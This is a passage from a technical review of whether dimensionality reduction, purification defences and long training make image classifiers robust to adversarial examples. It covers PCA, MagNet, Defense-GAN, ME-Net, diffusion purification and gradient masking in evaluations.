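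PCA can discard the non-robust components only if they have low variance. The paper doesn't give their ranks, but its training experiment offers a clue. Adversarial training that mainly protected high-variance components left the error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images at 22.10%, about the same as no protection. Protecting all components equally lowered it to 19.50%, and protecting mainly low-variance ones lowered it to 19.65%. High-variance components evidently needed little protection in this linear classifier, whereas Xiao and colleagues' deep network was highly vulnerable along them. This contrast fits the white-box trials, where PCA helped a linear SVM far more than it helped neural networks.

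Tanner and colleagues' theory also distinguishes directions that matter for the true label from those that don't. In their model, training can completely defend the irrelevant directions without reducing accuracy, but defending the relevant ones involves a trade-off. PCA can't make this distinction because it doesn't use the labels.

### Excess dimensions in the classifier

Salvatore and colleagues explain the unused dimensions differently. They argue that the number of dimensions in the network's own concepts matters, rather than the number in the images. Their method, which alters random noise until a network assigns a class more than 90% confidence, had shown that the images a standard network classifies this confidently fill nearly all of pixel space.

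Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for 18 networks with different robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. By the participation ratio, the class regions of a network with 43% robust accuracy still ranged from 1,397 dimensions for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The most robust networks averaged about 250, far more than real photographs have. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the region for deer had only 80 dimensions, and images from it looked like deer. They found the same trend on ImageNet.

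A simple model explains why a high dimension could make a network fragile. If the region for "cat" is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional pixel space, the expected squared distance to it from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. When d is close to D, the first term almost disappears, and a sufficiently large region is close to every image.

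The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method itself produces part of it. Pure noise fills almost all 3,072 dimensions. A fragile network classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the sample stays close to the noise and has a similar dimension. The measured dimension is therefore partly a measure of fragility. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often more than 95% confident. Some of the fall in dimension may come from sampling a more extreme part of the robust networks' regions.

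Salvatore and colleagues did not test a network with PCA in front of it, but its behavior can be partly worked out from geometry. Suppose the projection keeps 512 of the 3,072 components. The network then ignores the other 2,560, so an image it classifies as a cat will still be classified as a cat however much those components change. In pixel space, the set of images it classifies as cats therefore extends along all 2,560 ignored directions, far more than the 250 dimensions of the most robust networks. This would be true even if the classifier were perfectly robust, so a high dimension in pixel space doesn't always mean that a network is fragile.

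It makes more sense to count dimensions within the retained subspace, where the region can have at most 512. But PCA also lowers D in the formula from 3,072 to 512, so if the region still fills nearly all the available dimensions, D − d remains close to zero. The main directions of the networks' regions matched the leading components of real photographs barely better than chance, which gives no reason to expect PCA to target the excess dimensions. To shrink a region inside the retained subspace, a network has to learn to reject unnatural combinations of the components it receives, and ordinary training on projected photographs includes no examples of them.

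## Autoencoders, generative models and other non-linear reductions

PCA can keep only a flat subspace. A reduction that followed the curved data manifold could also remove the off-manifold directions inside that subspace. Shamir and colleagues' restricted attacks suggest that this might help a lot.

Several groups have built defences on this idea by putting a model of ordinary images in front of the classifier to clean up its input. These defences looked robust at first, but much or all of the gain disappeared in later tests. The cleaning step may have masked the gradient, so that the first attacks missed adversarial examples that were there all along, or adversarial examples may survive even a cleaning step that works perfectly. We would learn much about the redundancy explanation only from the second kind of failure.

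### Autoencoders

An autoencoder whose layers are all linear can at best find the same subspace as PCA, but non-linear layers allow it to follow a curved surface.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejects any image that its autoencoder reconstructs poorly, since that image probably lies far from the manifold. A reformer then replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction. Against a Carlini-Wagner attacker who knew the classifier but not the defense, MagNet either rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of adversarial MNIST digits and 93.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

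Meng and Chen found that the reformer alone did not stop an attacker who knew its parameters. They trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, and accuracy against such an attacker was 0.0% for seven of them and 0.1% for the eighth. They therefore proposed choosing an autoencoder at random for each image, which kept accuracy above 80% when the attacker had to guess which one was used.

Keeping MagNet's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, fooled MagNet, including its detectors, on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 photographs without access to the defender's autoencoders. The mean l2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, and a fully informed attacker would need no more than that.

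MagNet is a poor test of dimension reduction, though, because its autoencoders hardly compress anything. For MNIST, the reformer's narrowest layer holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, compared with 784 pixels. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder learned to remove noise without shrinking the image at any layer, and its middle layers hold three numbers per pixel, as the image itself does.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, which trains a network to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. The mean distortion of their attack rose only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The repaired images were a mean distance of 5.8 from the originals, further than the adversarial images at 4.3. A non-linear cleaning step can therefore enlarge a perturbation, which PCA never does.

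### Projection onto a generator's output

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, tested a much closer counterpart to project-and-reconstruct. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G learns to turn a short random code z into a realistic image. To classify an image x, their defence searches for the code whose image is nearest:

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

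The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. The classifier then receives G(z*) in place of x, so all its inputs are images that the generator can produce. These images form a curved surface with no more dimensions than the code.

In the first white-box tests, Defense-GAN raised one convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST digits under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 14.1% to 98.9%. Under FGSM with an l∞ limit of 0.3, it raised accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST under FGSM, and 82.1% on classifying photographs of faces as male or female under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

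The Carlini-Wagner result should have raised suspicion, because that attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation and so ought to fool any classifier eventually. An exact gradient is difficult to compute because it has to pass back through all 200 search steps, and Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as a strength of the method.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, first tested the principle of the defence separately from its implementation, by searching for adversarial examples among the generator's own images of digits. They found one every time, at a mean l2 distance of about 2.1 from the original digit, compared with the 1.45 needed without a defence. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged and the classifier would still get it wrong, so gradient masking can't explain this failure.

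An increase of 46% is small for such a large reduction in dimension, and it probably overstates the protection. The distance of 2.1 includes the gap between the real digit and the generator's closest copy of it, so the attacker may have moved less than that along the surface. Shamir and colleagues' MNIST attacker, by contrast, needed 3.6 times the usual perturbation when restricted to 16 on-manifold directions, though the two factors are only roughly comparable because the networks and the models of the manifold differ. A generator can also produce shapes that nobody would write, so some of these adversarial examples may lie on the generator's surface but off the manifold of real digits.

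The working version of Defense-GAN was harder to fool than one with a perfect search would have been, because it often returns a different image when it receives one that is already on the surface. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 55%. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (*The Robust Manifold Defense*, 2017, revised 2019) reduced it to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

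All three figures are for attacks allowed an l2 perturbation of up to about 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool the undefended network. They show that the early white-box results were wrong, but not that Defense-GAN gives no protection against smaller perturbations. The factor of 1.46 better measures what the reduction itself achieves.

Jalal and colleagues had more success using a generator during training. They combined ordinary adversarial training with training on pairs of similar generated images for which the classifier gave different outputs. On MNIST, robust accuracy against perturbations of l2 size 1.5 rose to 96.26%, from 91.88% for the best earlier method. They attribute the gain to searching for training examples among the generator's short input codes, which is easier than searching among pixels and can find harder examples. The finished classifier still takes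 all 784 pixels as input, so the gain doesn't come from reducing the number of dimensions it uses.

### Matrix completion

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, simplify each image separately. They treat it as a matrix and count how many singular values account for 90% of its total energy. Each singular value measures the strength of a pattern shared across rows. Fewer than five are enough for most images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN, while images in Tiny-ImageNet, which are 64 pixels wide, need about ten.

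ME-Net deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix completion. If X is the image, the reconstruction M is the solution to

minimise ‖M‖* subject to Mᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ at the pixels kept

where ‖M‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. Minimising it favours images made of a few simple patterns. The classifier trains on ten reconstructions of each image, made with different random deletions.

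Yang and colleagues attacked a standard convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps at an l∞ limit of 8/255:

| Training | Robust accuracy without ME-Net | Robust accuracy with ME-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial | 45.0% | 52.8% |

With adversarial training, ME-Net added about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, 23 on SVHN and almost nothing on MNIST, where both versions were already above 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gain on SVHN to the especially simple structure of its images.

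One of their own tests is hard to reconcile with that account. They restricted the attacker to the strongest patterns of each original image, which completion should preserve. Such a restriction does not weaken an l2 attack against PCA, but it raised ME-Net's accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 64.9%. The unrestricted attacker must therefore have been using perturbations outside those patterns that survived completion. This can happen because ME-Net, like row-by-row PCA, recomputes its patterns for each altered image.

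ME-Net was also less robust than these tests suggested, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) circumvented it. The paper used ME-Net as a case study because similar randomised defences had already been broken, yet Yang and colleagues had tested theirs thoroughly and judged it sound. The earlier attacks had relied on approximate gradients, so the 40.8% for ME-Net alone should count as an upper limit on its robustness.

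### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues turned this into a defence called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first adds noise to the image,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys detail that the classifier needs.

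DiffPure does not compress an image into a short code, and its output has as many numbers as its input. But its corrections move the image back towards the data, as in Stanczuk and colleagues' dimension estimates, so it approximates a projection onto a curved manifold and belongs with the reductions.

Noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation overall and still hide it poorly. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values. The noise has a total l2 length of about 11, while an l∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation of at most about 1.7. But the noise is spread over every direction, and along the direction of the perturbation it typically amounts to only 0.2, so a perturbation of length 1.7 is more than eight times as large there. The diffusion model may remove the perturbation along with the noise or keep it as part of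 the picture, and an informed attacker can look for one that the model keeps.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and celebrity face photographs, and reported that it did much better than earlier purifiers under several strong attacks. These results were difficult to check. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles for earlier attacks: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the output. Nie and colleagues had computed gradients with a method that saves memory, but *NADD* (2026) points out that these gradients are not exact.

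Later evaluations lowered the estimates of robustness. Lee and Kim analysed the existing tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and recommended a more reliable procedure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole system and found that DiffPure and a related purifier did worse than originally reported. In *ADBM* (2024), which also used full gradients, DiffPure with five denoising steps had a robust accuracy of 31.25% and an ordinary accuracy of 68.75% with one sampling method. With another, its robust accuracy was 42.16% and its ordinary accuracy was 92.38%.

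*Keep It Real* (2025) gives a small example of gradient masking. In a first test, accuracy was higher under attack (69%) than without an attack, so the gradients were evidently useless. A second test attacked a weaker, nine-step purifier, using 64 photographs that the system had classified correctly. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1% after 100 attack steps. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the purifier's randomness occasionally causes a wrong label even without an attack.

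*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why the first estimates were too high. It compares diffusion with simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression. Simple filters barely alter a clean image, so an attacker can ignore them when computing gradients and still get useful ones. Diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images, so this shortcut fails. The study also finds that purifiers seldom restore the original image. More often they smooth the perturbation or turn it in a consistent direction, so they fall short of the ideal of projecting the image back onto the manifold.

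An attack that uses exact gradients may still miss some adversarial examples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web pages that AI agents read. Running the attack for longer lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for one diffusion purifier and 2.5 points for another. The researchers also raised the l∞ limit to 128/255, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey and make the page unreadable. Accuracy was still 30% and 35%. This check covered only ten pages, and a few correct decisions may have been luck, but accuracy should have been closer to zero if the attack had found every adversarial example.

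Even so, diffusion purification probably gives some protection. The 31% and 42% accuracies in *ADBM* are well above those of undefended networks, which usually fall to about zero at the standard perturbation limits. This protection may not come from following the manifold, because DiffPure adds random noise before classification, as randomized smoothing does, and noise can make a classifier more robust without any dimensionality reduction.

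### Colour photographs

Tests of these methods partly make up for the lack of white-box tests of PCA on colour images. PixelDefend, another defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, uses a generative model to change a CIFAR-10 photograph into a more probable one nearby. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 46% at 8/255, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust, much as projection did not improve Prach and Lampert's robust network.

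These results make it less likely that PCA fails only because it is linear. If it did, a reasonable approximation to the curved manifold should have produced a large gain in robustness that survived better attacks. However, the strongest evidence against such a gain comes from handwritten digits. Defense-GAN is the only method here that forces every image onto a low-dimensional surface, and the later evaluations that measured its true robustness used MNIST. The original paper reports tests on face photographs but makes no claim for CIFAR-10.

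None of these experiments isolates the effect of dimension either. PixelDefend, DiffPure and MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder all leave every pixel free to vary. ME-Net and DiffPure add randomness, and ME-Net also trains the classifier on ten versions of each image. A generative model introduces its own errors and may blur the detail that separates the classes. A cleaner experiment would vary the length of a generator's code, retrain the classifier each time and keep everything else fixed, as Carlini and Wagner did with the number of principal components. Without such an experiment, a defense might fail because it models the manifold poorly, or succeed because of noise or extra training data.

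### Reductions that do help

Dimensionality reduction can improve robustness when it is combined with a method that already provides some. Awasthi and colleagues, for example, improved robustness by combining PCA with randomized smoothing. They used ordinary PCA for l2 certificates, but for l∞ certificates they chose the subspace partly for robustness.

Their procedure builds a subspace from some leading principal components and sparse components fitted to what remains. It then computes an upper bound on the largest l2 shift that an l∞ perturbation of size 1 can cause in that subspace. It repeats this with different mixtures of the two kinds of component and, among the subspaces whose reconstruction error is below a set level, keeps the one with the smallest bound. The selected subspace therefore doesn't have to capture the most variance.

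The bound converts one kind of certificate into the other:

guaranteed l∞ size = guaranteed l2 size / largest l2 shift

With their bound of 30.2 for CIFAR-10, a guaranteed l2 radius of 0.5 gives a guaranteed l∞ radius of 0.0165, which is 83% larger than the 0.0090 guaranteed without a projection. Certified accuracy was also significantly higher with the projection than without it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across a range of training settings.

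This is good evidence that choosing directions for robustness can help on colour photographs, although the guarantees cover spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Awasthi and colleagues compared their subspace only with no projection, so it is unclear how much ordinary PCA would have achieved.

The other success is in a different task, novelty detection. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, by Lo, Oza and Patel, is about systems that learn a single class, such as the digit 8, and flag anything else. An autoencoder trains only on the known class, and the system flags an image as novel if its reconstruction error is large. An attacker tries to raise the error for images of the known class and lower it for novel ones.

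Lo, Oza and Patel applied PCA to the autoencoder's code. The code has a long vector at each of 16 positions in the image. A first PCA step replaces each vector with one number, and a second reduces the 16 numbers to eight. The components are learned together with the network, which also receives adversarial training. The table gives the AUROC under PGD, where guessing would score 50%:

| Dataset | l∞ limit | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with PCA |
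|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 5.1% | 35.7% | 70.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 8.8% | 36.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.4% | 14.5% | 24.6% |

The last two columns both include adversarial training, so the difference between them is a fair measure of what PCA adds. The PCA steps are linear once training ends and don't mask gradients. Two further attacks, designed specifically to account for the PCA steps, were no more effective than PGD.

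Lo, Oza and Patel argue that detection can tolerate a loss of detail that classification can't. A classifier has to preserve the differences between all its classes, while a detector has to reconstruct only one class and works better if it reconstructs everything else badly. On MNIST without an attack, adding PCA to the adversarially trained detector even raised its AUROC from 96.1% to 97.3%.

The argument is plausible for digits and clothing, but the detector never worked well on colour photographs. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 57.7% without an attack, hardly better than guessing. Under attack it was 24.6%, which means that the detector usually gave novel images lower novelty scores than images of the class it was trained on.

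## Training experiments on slowly learned low-variance features

Most defences built on the redundancy explanation change the images that a classifier receives. In 2024, Haldar and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. They suggested that removing unused dimensions had not made classifiers robust because a classifier often needs low-variance features, and learns them so slowly that ordinary training usually ends before the decision boundary is in the right place. If so, longer training or a better optimisation method should make a network robust without training on adversarial examples.

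### Overlapping classes

Haldar and colleagues illustrate the idea with birds and insects. Suppose size varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but the largest insects are bigger than the smallest birds. A classifier that uses only size gets nearly every animal right. To classify the rest correctly, it needs a feature that varies much less, such as mouthpart shape.

Their data model has d high-variance features with a spread of S and g low-variance features with a spread of s. In each high-variance feature, one class is distributed uniformly from −k to l − k and the other from k − l to k, so the classes overlap between −k and k. In each low-variance feature, each class is distributed uniformly around its own mean. ν measures how much the classes overlap in the high-variance features. When ν = 0, those features are enough to separate the classes.

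If the classes do overlap, a classifier that uses only the high-variance features has to guess in the overlap. A 50/50 guess has a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the average loss levels off at around 0.69ν, where ν is the fraction of examples in the overlap. If ν is 1%, that is only 0.007, so training seems to have finished even though the classifier has barely begun to use the low-variance features. Haldar and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence".

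### Curvature and training time

Their theorems cover logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, and a two-layer network without ReLU, which also computes a linear function. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w a short way down the slope of the loss:

w ← w − α∇L

The step size α is the same for every weight. How large it can be depends on the loss's curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as a weight changes. In logistic regression, the curvature for a weight is roughly proportional to the variance of the feature it multiplies. A weight on a high-variance feature therefore sits in a steep, narrow valley, and steps much larger than 1/S² would overshoot it. A weight on a low-variance feature sits in a wide, shallow valley, where the same step covers only a small part of the distance to the bottom. In the simplest case, with a bowl-shaped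 loss and α = 1/S², the remaining error after T steps is

(1 − s²/S²)ᵀ × initial error

If S is ten times s, each step removes 1% of the remaining error, and removing 99% of the error takes about 460 steps. If S is a hundred times s, the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps. By the theorem, the training time for low-variance features is (S/s)² times a logarithm of the accuracy required. The time for high-variance features doesn't depend on this ratio, so at a ratio of 10, low-variance features need about 100 times as much training as high-variance ones.

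Second-order methods avoid the problem by dividing each step by the curvature, which lengthens the steps where the loss is flat. Calculating the full curvature of a neural network is impractical, so Haldar and colleagues used KFAC, which approximates it layer by layer.

The theorem states a minimum training time, but its proof only shows that this much training is enough. The claim is still plausible because the slow rate is exact for a bowl-shaped loss. More seriously, the proof assumes that there is a best set of weights for training to approach. No such set exists if the two kinds of feature together separate the classes perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss further. Haldar and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the weights to a bounded region.

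Without that restriction, the loss of an L-layer network eventually falls only slightly faster than 1/t with training time t, while the weights grow as (log t)^(1/L), as Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. The 100-fold figure need not hold in that regime, which is the relevant one for a network that classifies all its training images correctly.

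### Training for thousands of epochs

Haldar and colleagues tested their account on convolutional networks with ordinary training. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained a small network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared Adam, a popular first-order method, with a version of Adam that used KFAC. For CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network with Adam alone for 4,000 epochs, because they had only one graphics processor.

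The training loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, and ordinary test accuracy hardly changed after that. But robust accuracy under PGD kept rising, and it rose much faster with KFAC. The highest figures were:

| Dataset | Method | Epochs | l∞ limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 40% |
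| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 4,000 | 8/255 | about 60% |

These results would be remarkable if they were correct. Mądry and colleagues reported 3.5% robust accuracy for an ordinary MNIST network at the same limit. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached only 46%, so ordinary training would have beaten the standard defence by 14 points.

The gains disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation changing the classifier that training approaches. Training without it tends to maximise the smallest margin, but theory for simple networks indicates that batch normalisation tends to make all the margins equal, which can leave the boundary closer to the data.

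They also use their account to explain why adversarial training works. Perturbing the training images adds variation in every direction, which narrows the ratio between S and s and speeds up learning. Random noise with the same spread in each direction would narrow the ratio just as much, so training on noisy images would be a simple test of this explanation.

### Gradients that round to zero

The attack in these experiments was weak. It used a single starting point, moved each pixel by 2/255 per step, and took only enough steps to reach the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10 that meant four steps, compared with the 1,000 that Yang and colleagues used against ME-Net. The small number of steps can't fully explain the results, though, because the same attack still fooled the networks that used batch normalisation.

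Gradient masking is a more likely problem, because it would get worse as training continued. The usual loss for an image depends on how far the score of the right label is ahead of the others:

L = log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−gapⱼ))

where gapⱼ is the lead over wrong label j. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss simply by enlarging its weights, which widens all the gaps. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient shrinks exponentially.

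PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries don't weaken the attack, but entries that round to zero do. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the right label rounds to exactly 1 when its score exceeds every other label's by more than about 17. The attack then loses the part of the gradient that would lower the right label's score. When all the gaps exceed roughly 100, the whole gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the image.

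*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that this problem can make PGD fail "catastrophically". *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates it on a CIFAR-10 network at almost the same limit that Haldar and colleagues used. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which can't change any prediction, made the same attack far more successful.

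The failure can also occur in ordinarily trained networks with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three convolutional networks seemed to keep some robustness to PGD even when the attacker could change the image without limit, which is impossible for a real classifier of this kind. The cause was again gradients rounded to zero, and an attack based on differences between the networks' output scores overcame the problem.

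Masking would explain most of what Haldar and colleagues observed. Apparent robustness would rise long after the loss was near zero. An optimiser that takes longer steps where the loss is flat would make the scores grow faster, so apparent robustness would also rise faster. Masking might also explain the results with batch normalisation, which stops a network from raising its scores by enlarging the weights of its earlier layers. This explanation is less certain because batch normalisation does not always prevent masking. The parameter count Mahmood and colleagues give for VGG-16, one of their three networks, matches a version with batch normalisation.

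A simple check of the attack would be to raise the l∞ limit to 0.5, as in the all-grey test of the diffusion purifiers. True robust accuracy on MNIST then can't exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit, so any higher figure would mean the attack had failed. Nobody appears to have published this check or a stronger attack on these networks. The abstract of the 2026 version by Haldar and colleagues repeats that robustness "improves significantly" but doesn't mention a stronger attack.

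### Other long training runs

Results from two other groups suggest that part of the robustness gain from long training is real. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, raising the step size as the loss fell. They measured robustness with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares the class scores directly and so doesn't depend on the vanishing loss.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
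|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalised margin is the correct class's smallest lead on any training image, divided by the size of the weights so that scaling them up doesn't change it. A larger normalised margin provably raises a lower bound on robustness. On test images, robust accuracy improved noticeably between epochs 38 and 935 for l2 perturbations above about 0.2. Over the next 9,000 epochs, the margin more than doubled, but robust accuracy improved little or not at all. The shape of the robust accuracy curves barely changed when Lyu and Li varied the attack settings.

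PGD could fail badly on Lyu and Li's final network. Its loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² means that the right label's score is about 2,000 higher than the next label's, roughly twenty times the gap at which the gradient rounds to zero. Lyu and Li needed special arithmetic to continue training. Haldar and colleagues' networks probably didn't reach such extreme values with standard software, but a gap of 100 on a typical image would have been enough to stop the attack.

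*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, and calls it delayed robustness. The attack was PGD, with 100 steps on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. As in Haldar and colleagues' experiments, batch normalisation removed the effect or greatly delayed it.

In one of Humayun and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard 18-layer network without batch normalisation eventually became almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered photographs. Even the best adversarially trained networks have a large gap between these two accuracies, so masking probably contributed here as well. Humayun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a set of attacks designed to detect masking, and report that robustness to it rose too. However, they describe this rise as happening while the network's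 ordinary test accuracy was still improving, and a network that classifies more images correctly will usually classify more of them correctly under attack.

Humayun and colleagues explain the effect without mentioning low-variance features. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a different linear function in each. They counted how many borders between regions pass close to an image. During training the count usually fell, then rose, then fell again as the borders moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary. Robustness improved during this second fall. They argue that batch normalisation prevents this by pulling the borders towards the training data. Their experiments support the observation that robustness can arrive late, but not Haldar and colleagues' explanation.

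Together, these experiments make it credible that long training modestly improves robustness on MNIST, but they do not support a robust accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10.

### Consequences for PCA

Haldar and colleagues did not test PCA, but their account implies that when classes overlap in the leading components, a classifier remains vulnerable whether PCA discards the other components or keeps them. Discarding them removes the features that could separate the classes, so the boundary has to run through the overlap, where some images are on the wrong side and others are very close to it. More training can't help, because the input no longer contains those features. If PCA keeps them, gradient descent still learns them slowly. This would explain the dilemma even if the theorems about unused dimensions are correct.

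Under this account, training time depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest variances that matter, so removing the lowest-variance components should speed up the learning of those that remain. If the first component has 10,000 times the variance of the last useful one, and PCA removes every component with less than a hundredth of the first one's variance, the slowest remaining weight should converge about 100 times sooner. Researchers could test whether robustness then appears earlier in a long training run with PCA than in one without it, as it should if the retained components still separate the classes.

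This account fits existing results poorly. It doesn't explain why PCA made Bhagoji and colleagues' linear SVM six times more robust. Slow learning is also an unlikely cause of that SVM's vulnerability, because standard software can find a linear SVM's optimal weights almost exactly.

Anti-whitening is even harder to explain. It should make a network more vulnerable by slowing the learning of low-variance features, but it worked about as well as PCA. Tanay and Griffin's whitened SVM was also extremely easy to fool, even though whitening should prevent slow learning.

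Whitening also lowers the penalty on large weights for low-variance components, which may be why it did harm. But a second-order method has a similar side effect. For a linear classifier, dividing each step by a fixed estimate of the curvature is equivalent to gradient descent on rescaled data. If the estimate is the covariance matrix, the rescaled data are whitened, and the method would then favour a large margin in the whitened space, which can be a tiny margin in pixels. Haldar and colleagues therefore need more support for their argument that second-order methods reach the same robust classifier sooner.

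### Too little weight or too much

The slow-learning account contradicts the older argument for PCA, made by Bhagoji and colleagues, that classifiers give low-variance features too much weight. Haldar and colleagues argue that classifiers give these features too little weight because training stops too early.

Both can be true of the same classifier, for attacks of different sizes. Take again the two classes with a high-variance feature A, with averages of ±1 and a spread of 1, and a low-variance feature B, with averages of ±0.05 and a spread of 0.01. The curvature along B is about 770 times smaller, so gradient descent starting from zero learns A quickly and then slowly raises the weight on B. With the weight on A fixed at 1, accuracy changes as follows:

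| Weight on B | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.01 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| 10 | 93% | 92% | 69% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 9% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Learning B protects the classifier from an attacker who can move an image by 0.01 but makes it fail against one who can move it by 0.1. The effect reverses at 0.05, the distance from the midpoint to either class average along B. A low-variance feature can make a classifier robust only if it separates the classes by more than the attacker can move an image.

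This condition is hard to meet for photographs. Components 513 to 3,072 of CIFAR-10 hold about 2% of the variance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two random photographs typically differ by an l2 distance of about 2.8 along these components combined. Moving one photograph halfway to the other requires a change of size 1.4, and the limit of 8/255 per pixel allows an l2 size of up to 1.7. The pixel limit prevents an attacker from making exactly this change, but it leaves little room for a safe margin. Prach and Lampert's robust network could not use these components even at an l2 size of 0.14. If long training did make a CIFAR-10 network robust at 8/255, low-variance features would probably not be the reason.

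The published measurements of SVM weights conflict, and they can't settle the disagreement because they describe classifiers only at the end of training. A better experiment would save a network at intervals during a long training run and measure how strongly its output depends on each principal component. For a linear classifier, this is the weight cᵢ. For a deep network, it could be the average size of vᵢᵀ∇(z_right − z_wrong), where vᵢ is the component and z_right and z_wrong are the scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label. Dividing by the length of the gradient would cancel the general growth of the scores. At each interval, an attack on the score differences would be used to measure mean distortion and robust accuracy at several distortion limits.

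If the network becomes easier to fool as low-variance components gain influence, those components are getting too much weight. If it becomes harder to fool, they had too little, as Haldar and colleagues argue. The network might also become harder to fool as the components lose influence. That would suggest that its earlier vulnerability came from random starting weights that training was slow to remove, as in Melamed and colleagues' theory.

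Because other things also change during training, the experiment would need a further step to isolate the effect of slow learning. In a network whose first layer is fully connected, researchers could replace the low-variance part of the first-layer weights at an early stage of training with the same part from a late stage, leaving everything else unchanged. If slow learning causes the vulnerability, and ordinary accuracy does not drop after the replacement, the early network should become more robust without further training.
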